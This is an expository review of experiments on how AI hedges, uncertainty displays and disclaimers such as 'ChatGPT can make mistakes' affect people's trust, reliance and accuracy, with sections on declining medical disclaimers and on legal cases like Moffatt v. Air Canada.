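### Hedges on right and wrong answers alike

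In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured trust and reliance in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Copilot replies. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong.

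One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half of the answers. These were first-person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
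| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 percentage points and raised accuracy by 8.9. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 3.3 points and raised accuracy by 4.0, but these effects were not statistically significant. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy either, so it is still uncertain whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

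Poelitz and colleagues summarise this experiment as showing no gain in accuracy. Their summary does not match the comparison between groups. It matches only the comparison within the first-person group, where people were right on 75.7% of hedged questions and 73.6% of unhedged ones.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. Hedging still helped because it led people to check other sources, which were more accurate than the AI. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of questions with hedged answers and 23.0% of those without. The AI was right half the time, whereas people without it, who nearly always searched, were right 74.2% of the time.

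### The cost when the answer is right

An AI that is right more often gives readers less to gain from looking elsewhere. Kim and colleagues split their results by whether the AI was right, in an analysis that they had not planned in advance:

| Share of people's final answers that were correct | Unhedged | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first-person hedges | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| AI right, impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% |
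| AI wrong, first-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| AI wrong, impersonal hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge therefore cost 3.7 points on a right answer and gained 8.4 on a wrong one. If an AI is right on a share $a$ of questions and hedges at random, the average effect of a hedge on people's accuracy is

$$-3.7\,a + 8.4\,(1-a)$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below about 0.69. For impersonal hedges, the corresponding limit is about 0.57. If the same effects held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points and an impersonal one by about 9.

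These limits are rough. On questions the AI got right, neither hedged group did worse than the group that saw no hedges (90.2% and 88.7%, against 88.5%), so hedging may do less harm than the table suggests. It also helped only partly, since people who saw a first-person hedge on a wrong answer still accepted it 48% of the time.

### Hedges aimed at the errors

In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied, a person describes a piece and a model has to find it. The researchers showed recordings to 210 people in five groups, who judged each placement. The model had chosen the wrong piece about 64% of the time. One group could see the board, and the four groups in the table could not. The first group in the table saw only the model's original messages. The other three also saw a precise description of the chosen piece, and two of those three also saw hedges.

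| | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description and hedges on errors only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description and hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

In the group with hedges only on errors, the researchers used the answer key to mark about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the last group, a hedge appeared whenever the model's separately measured uncertainty was high. This rule marked 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on errors, hardly more than the 64% expected from random marking.

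If 36 of 100 placements were right, readers would make about 11 more correct decisions with hedges on only the wrong placements than with the description alone. With hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, they would make about 2 fewer. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly aimed hedges can do more harm than good. The difference between the two kinds of hedge is well supported, but the small loss relative to the description alone could be due to chance.

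Hedges placed almost at random helped in the medical experiment but not in the puzzle, probably because the medical participants could look up the answer, while the puzzle participants had only a recording to judge. Readers who can check an answer need little more than a prompt to do so, but hedges help other readers only if they appear on the wrong answers.

### What readers take a phrase to mean

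In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game about capital cities. To isolate the effect of wording, they showed players only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and hid the answer. Players chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or used a plain statement such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. Leaving out doubt therefore makes an answer sound about as sure as claiming certainty does. Players probably avoided hedged answers more than people do in everyday use, because they could look up an answer without penalty and saw no answer on the screen that might have seemed plausible.

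In an interactive version, new groups of 25 players saw Marvin's answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. When Marvin expressed certainty about every right answer and doubt about every wrong one, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

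For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Its stated confidence was accurate from then on, but these players made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. Players who instead saw five right answers worded with needless doubt recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence is harder to repair than early underconfidence.

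People also rely on the same phrase to different degrees in different settings. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a similar game, again with hidden answers, and recruited 50 people for each of three experiments. In one, each person played with two agents. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the doubtful one. Players presumably judged each phrase against the agent's usual tone, so "pretty sure" sounded stronger from the doubtful agent.

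But players trusted the doubtful agent less. They rated it as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident agent), and only 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. Kim and colleagues' participants were also less inclined to use the system when it hedged in the first person. A developer who judges a chatbot by how much people like using it would therefore have a reason to remove hedges, even ones that improve people's decisions.

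Players relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Opening the reply with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7% on average, even though a greeting has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

A reader's impression of a model's confidence can be much less accurate than the model's token probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence derived from the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates.

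In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. However, long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the opening phrase and the answer.

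Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant saw a whole series of well-matched hedges.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not change the accuracy of their answers. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. This fits the difference between the medical and puzzle experiments,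 because doubt helps most when the reader can consult another source.

Terranova and colleagues compared internal, stated and perceived confidence in seven languages. For each of 80 expressions per language, seven to ten native speakers gave a lower and an upper limit for the model's apparent confidence in its answer. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi. It ran from 47% to 69% in Italian and from 34% to 60% in Japanese. The true disagreement may be greater, because the researchers excluded speakers whose readings of very certain or very doubtful phrases were far from the expected values.

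They then used these readings to estimate how a person would understand the hedges of 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedges as people would read them, and stated percentages. Much of the accuracy in the model's confidence is therefore lost before it reaches the reader. On open questions, hedges had a somewhat lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.490 compared with 0.537), but both were very poorly calibrated. The study did not measure whether anyone relied on the answers.

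### Uncertainty for each word or step

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful sentences, so marking uncertainty in more detail ought to help readers decide what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. The baseline group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw the same answers with either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words with low token probability.

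Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. They agreed on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% in the baseline group. The diagram left agreement about the same, but people who saw it checked answers less. They followed links on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The single score made people slightly less confident in their final answers without clearly changing how often they agreed with the AI. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

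Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess the answer without leaving the page. If so, readers replaced a check against outside sources with the model's own account of its uncertainty, which is less reliable when that account is overconfident. The shading can also mislead, because every word of a false statement can have a high token probability, and a reader may take the unshaded words as safe. The experiment did not test the suggestion about the diagram, and the displays differed in their graphics and in how the researchers measured uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

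### Unhedged errors among hedged answers

If a model hedges some of its answers, readers may think the others are more reliable than they are. Researchers who study warning labels call this the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online texts, notes that users may assume that text without highlights has no problems.

Some increase in confidence is justified. Let $a$ be the share of right answers, $h_r$ the share of right answers with a hedge, and $h_w$ the share of wrong answers with one. The chance that an unhedged answer is right is

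$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no hedge}) = \frac{a(1-h_r)}{a(1-h_r) + (1-a)(1-h_w)}$$

In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 answers were hedged, this chance rises from 70% for all answers to 90%. But with the figures from Sadi and colleagues, who found no hedge in about three quarters of wrong answers, it rises only from 56% to 60%.

Two of the experiments allow a partial test, because they include a group that saw the same kind of answers without any hedges:

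| | Accepted wrong answers, no hedges anywhere | Accepted unhedged wrong answers, hedges on others |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | 67% | 56% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges | 67% | 67% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, hedges on errors only | 51% | 37% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 56% | 62% |

People accepted unhedged errors more often in only one of the four comparisons, and that 6-point rise could be chance. In two others, they accepted these errors less often, perhaps because hedges elsewhere had made them warier of the whole system. Neither experiment was designed to test this effect, so the comparisons are exploratory.

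Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, and people in neither experiment learned which answers were right, so they had little reason to conclude that an answer without a hedge was safe. Players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game did get feedback, and when the wording was accurate, their reliance on confident answers rose from 94% in the early rounds to 99% later. An unhedged error should gain the most trust after a long run like this, when readers have learned that unhedged answers are safe. The game didn't test that case, because with accurate wording every wrong answer came with an expression of doubt.

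## How readers respond to general disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not help readers decide which answers to doubt. It could still make them trust the system less and check or reject more of what they read. Or they might ignore it, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Trusting a chatbot less helps readers only if they do something useful as a result. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and a reader accepts 80% of its answers, right or wrong. If a disclaimer lowers that to 60% for right and wrong answers alike, the reader accepts 2 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile if the reader looks up the rejected answers elsewhere, and probably not otherwise. Experiments on disclaimers should therefore record responses to right and wrong answers separately, but many do not.

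### A reminder to verify

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of two photographed jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans. People first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

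For one group, every piece of advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a warning that the chatbot might not know the whole context. A control group saw the same advice without the disclaimer. A third group saw advice with its less probable words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that left the reader to work out the final answer.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. On the logic questions, accepting the advice meant switching to the option it recommended. On the jars, they measured how far people moved towards it:

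$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 300 chickpeas, reads that there are 500 and settles on 400 has a $w$ of 0.5. Advice counted as helpful if following it would have improved the person's answer. The last column of the table shows the share of helpful advice people accepted divided by the share of unhelpful advice they accepted, so 1 means they did not distinguish between the two.

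| | Accepted helpful advice | Accepted unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Jars, no disclaimer ($w$ above 0.5) | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars, disclaimer ($w$ above 0.5) | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Jars, no disclaimer ($w$ above 0.99) | 47% | 32% | 1.45 |
| Jars, disclaimer ($w$ above 0.99) | 39% | 21% | 1.91 |

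On the logic questions, the disclaimer lowered overreliance by 12 percentage points, and people accepted slightly more of the helpful advice (71%, up from 66%). The ratio improved significantly (p = 0.04). The other two changes lowered overreliance more, but people also accepted less of the helpful advice. The disclaimer's advantage over them depends partly on the increase in accepted helpful advice, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Each person answered only two logic questions, and the researchers tested three changes on several measures, so this is modest evidence for a real improvement.

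The groups did not differ significantly in how many logic questions they finally got right. Part of the reason is that people's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so many of those who resisted bad advice kept a wrong answer of their own. The researchers still scored this as a good decision about the advice.

On the jars, the disclaimer made people more reluctant to follow advice of either kind. Taking the figures for $w$ above 0.5 at face value, it prevented 8 bad decisions per 100 pieces of unhelpful advice and caused 6 per 100 pieces of helpful advice. If a share $a$ of the advice is helpful, the net gain per 100 pieces is

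$$8(1-a) - 6a$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below about 0.57. In the experiment, bad advice was common. With a chatbot whose advice improved on people's own answers 90% of the time, the same reluctance would cost about 5 good decisions per 100.

Bo and colleagues suggest that on the logic questions the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. The advice on the jars was longer and more detailed, and some people may have adopted it to save effort while others skipped it. The jar advice was also harder to check, because many of the beans in a photograph are hidden, whereas a reader can go back over a logical argument. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, which counts against the idea that they checked it much more carefully.

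The contrast between the two tasks may also be smaller than it looks. When the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the ratio for the jars rose by 0.46, about as much as it had for the logic questions (0.45), though the jar result was less certain (p = 0.2).

People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one (p = 0.02). This result combines all four groups, so the disclaimer did not cause it, and the experiment doesn't establish what did. The advice always came with reasons, and plausible reasons can reassure a reader whether or not they are sound, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations.

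The disclaimer seems to have reduced this problem a little. Among people who switched to the chatbot's answer, those who had seen the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good (p = 0.04), and no other group showed this difference. The disclaimer also led people to rate the advice as less helpful.

### A classroom test

In an earlier experiment, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024) tried a similar sentence on 199 students in a university database course. The students answered a question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. The question was hard for the tutor, which often misled them. On average, revising lowered their scores by 0.10 points out of 1, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

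Students whose tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer lost 0.05 points, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). The disclaimer group also changed slightly fewer of their choices, though that difference could easily be chance. Their messages to the tutor were longer, averaging 26 words instead of 22, and the researchers think this may mean they were supplying more of their own reasoning.

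This fits the result for the logic questions, but it does not isolate the effect on readers. The tutor wrote the disclaimers itself, following hidden instructions to end each reply with one and to ask students to be careful about its accuracy. Those instructions came before the answer, so they may have changed the advice as well as the students' response to it. The tutor was also often wrong on this question, so almost anything that made students rely on it less would have protected their scores.

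Students' comments suggest that they did not want to do the checking themselves. They asked for citations, links to course material and a guarantee from the instructor. One wanted any exam or assignment mistake that came from the tutor to count against the tutor.

### The notice on the chatbot's screen

The disclaimer people see most often is shorter and less direct. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses. The researchers had written the cases to fit both. The students then read an argument for the diagnosis they had not chosen, which they believed came from ChatGPT, and could change their choice. Half saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

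Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it. This is a weak test of whether the notice can reduce reliance, because the students relied little on the advice, giving it about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research of this kind. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis with the notice runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without it, or roughly 8% to 32% of diagnoses. And because both diagnoses fitted each case, the experiment couldn't show whether the notice helped students reject wrong advice in particular.

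The same notice had little effect on readers who had no medical training and were given a different task. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 American adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers had ChatGPT write it. Afterwards, readers rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

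The article moved readers towards its position, and the notice did not reduce this effect. The data were 5.8 times as likely if the notice made no difference to agreement as if it made one. The evidence that the notice made no difference to trust is much weaker, with a ratio of only 1.6, so it may have slightly reduced trust.

A longer warning, of 174 words, explained that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. People who read it before the article trusted AI-generated information less than people who had not read it, but the article influenced both groups about equally. The 26 scientists who used PaperTrail showed the same gap between trust and reliance, but the study of the longer warning had a much larger sample.

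In a second experiment, with 620 people and a new article full of invented experts and statistics, Spearing and colleagues added a correction after the text. They wrote that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and briefly gave the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008), while a longer version of the general warning again had no significant effect (p = 0.071). The difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction works better. Readers who received both agreed with the statements significantly less than readers who received either one alone.

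Spearing and colleagues think that readers who distrusted the source still lacked the knowledge to find the flaws in its arguments. A general disclaimer would not give readers that knowledge either.

Several experiments measured only what people thought of a text or its source. In a preregistered experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen, half of them after a warning that the origin and quality of its data were unknown. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the text. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The text contained no errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps people notice them.

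*Always Check Important Information!* reports three further experiments with scientific texts in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how readers perceived the text. Metzger and colleagues found in 2024 that telling people about a chatbot's limitations did not change their trust in it. An authoritative style, which runs through the whole answer rather than the one or two sentences of a disclaimer, did raise their trust.

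The results for the notice and for the reminder to verify don't necessarily conflict, because the wordings and the tasks differed. The reminder was part of each answer, told people what to do, and gave a reason in the first person. The notice describes ChatGPT in the third person. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, too, only the first-person hedges clearly lowered agreement. People in the logic experiment had already committed to their own answer and could compare the advice with it, while Spearing's readers had only the article. None of these experiments compared the two wordings on the same task.

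### Disclaimers that people read as honesty

People can seem more trustworthy when they admit their limits, and the same might be true of chatbots. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that AI disclaimers increase trust in this way and so create overconfidence. In the study, 52 participants, mostly young and highly educated, rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.

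Todkar's ratings don't show that a disclaimer raised trust, because he does not report how trust in the same kind of text differed with and without one. Trust in the AI texts averaged 3.84 out of 5 across all four versions, including the one without a disclaimer. This was the lowest average of the three subjects, though finance was almost level at 3.85. An average above the middle of the scale also doesn't show overconfidence, because the study did not test whether people believed anything false.

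The evidence for extra trust consists of comments that participants wrote at the end. One participant thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and was more confident in the information as a result. Comments like this show that some people read a disclaimer as honesty, but not how many do, or whether others lose as much trust as these people gain.

The study's main numerical result is that the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. People answered this question even when there was no disclaimer, with an average of 3.12 out of 5, so it is doubtful that the ratings measured influence at all. Todkar also takes the ratings for AI texts, 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, as a sign that people overlook banners. But with about 40 ratings in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference thirty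 times as large.

A study of labels that disclose AI authorship gives better evidence that a label can raise belief. Lin and Zhang had 433 people judge short science texts, some true and some false, with and without a label saying that AI had produced them. The label made true texts seem less credible and false ones more credible, so both effects moved readers away from the truth. But a label about who wrote a text does not warn readers that it may be wrong, and people may respond differently to the two kinds of label.

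There is very little evidence that disclaimers raise trust, though they might. In the experiments that compared trust or credibility directly, disclaimers either had no significant effect or lowered it.

### Repeated exposure

People who see the same warning many times may stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. Hospital staff experience a version of this called alarm fatigue, in which they learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Readers may well come to ignore a chatbot's fixed disclaimer too, because the more accurate the chatbot becomes, the more often the warning is unnecessary.

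Bo and colleagues raise this concern about their own result and expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short interactions. Their participants read four pieces of advice in about ten minutes. The students in the classroom experiment used the tutor for a single assignment, and Spearing's readers saw one notice. None of these experiments followed anyone for weeks, so they do not measure habituation. Any benefit they found may be larger than a regular user would get.

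Many participants in these experiments had probably seen the standard ChatGPT notice before and may have become used to it. The null results could therefore mean that the notice had lost its effect rather than that it never had one. Some people also miss a warning the first time it appears. In the German experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data. Excluding them did not produce a significant effect either, so inattention can't be the only reason the warning failed.

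### Warnings about where a system fails

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle errors from AI systems, with a focus on chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies provide. It separates three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check for one, and whether they ultimately rely on the answer. Checking has two parts, since someone can look for an error and not find it.

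General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that they have the weakest and most mixed effects. They see more promise in warnings about where a system tends to fail. Their main example is a 2023 study in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of case an AI system got wrong. In three areas, the descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

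This kind of warning could help readers find more errors. In the earlier example of 100 answers with 30 errors, a reader with time to check 40 answers chose them at random and found 12 errors. Suppose a warning names one type of question, and 40 of the answers, including 20 of the errors, are of that type. A reader who checks those 40 finds 20 errors. The warning is still fixed and is not based on any particular answer, but it directs readers to where errors are more frequent. Someone must first measure where the current version of the system fails, and the warning would mislead readers if a new version failed elsewhere.

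The evidence for specific warnings is thin. Blanchard and colleagues point out that studies usually cover one subject, such as medicine, so it is unclear whether people were careful because of the subject or for some other reason. Most studies also measure only reliance. If a warning doesn't change it, researchers can't tell whether people failed to become suspicious, didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each problem would need a different remedy.

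The review is less reliable where Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment with the logic questions and jars as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That experiment did not measure whether people became more aware of possible errors. People who saw the disclaimer behaved differently on the logic questions, but they did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate.

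Other features of an answer have more consistent effects than general warnings. According to the review, readers rely less on wrong answers that cite sources, probably because the sources make checking easier. It also reports that explanations on their own increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An organisation's advertising can also undermine its disclaimer, since customers who are told that a chatbot is reliable may assume that somebody has already checked its answers.

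### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models were writing fewer disclaimers while researchers were testing whether disclaimers work. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and early 2025 on 500 medical questions from real internet searches, asking each question three times. They looked for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or that its reply can't replace professional advice, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

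| Release year | Replies with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, but the size of the change from year to year depends on which models the researchers included. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies and accounts for most of that year's average over nine models. Rates in 2025 were more consistently low. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one in 1.8% of replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one in 2.1%.

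Even the early disclaimers were often missing where a mistake might do the most damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its replies about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and asked what the images meant. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. Averaging the four models from 2025 gives about 10%, which is still a decline, but a much smaller one.

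Models that interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show that any one model gave disclaimers more often with the images it was more likely to misread.

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers declined, because companies do not publish the relevant design decisions. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who did not take part in the study, suspects that companies want to win trust and increase use (quoted by O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*). The researchers used the models through developer interfaces, so their figures exclude any notice that a company displays on the chatbot's screen.

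One recommendation is to include a disclaimer in every medical reply and adapt it to how serious the case is. Judging by the experiments with the standard notice, an unvarying disclaimer would probably do little, and the loss of such disclaimers may have done little harm. But those experiments tested warnings about mistakes. A statement that the chatbot is not a doctor might change how someone acts if they did not already know that.

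### What disclaimers do in law

A disclaimer can also protect the company that displays it, though Blanchard and colleagues consider this protection limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision about an airline chatbot that gave a passenger misleading information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the first argument and held the airline responsible even though its website contained the right answer, which is more than a disclaimer provides.

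Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system invented, and have held the lawyers responsible for failing to check them. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases involving AI-invented material.

A court gave disclaimers more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the journalist's own doubts. It also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages. The reasonable reader is a legal standard that a court can apply without evidence of how often real readers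 heed such warnings.
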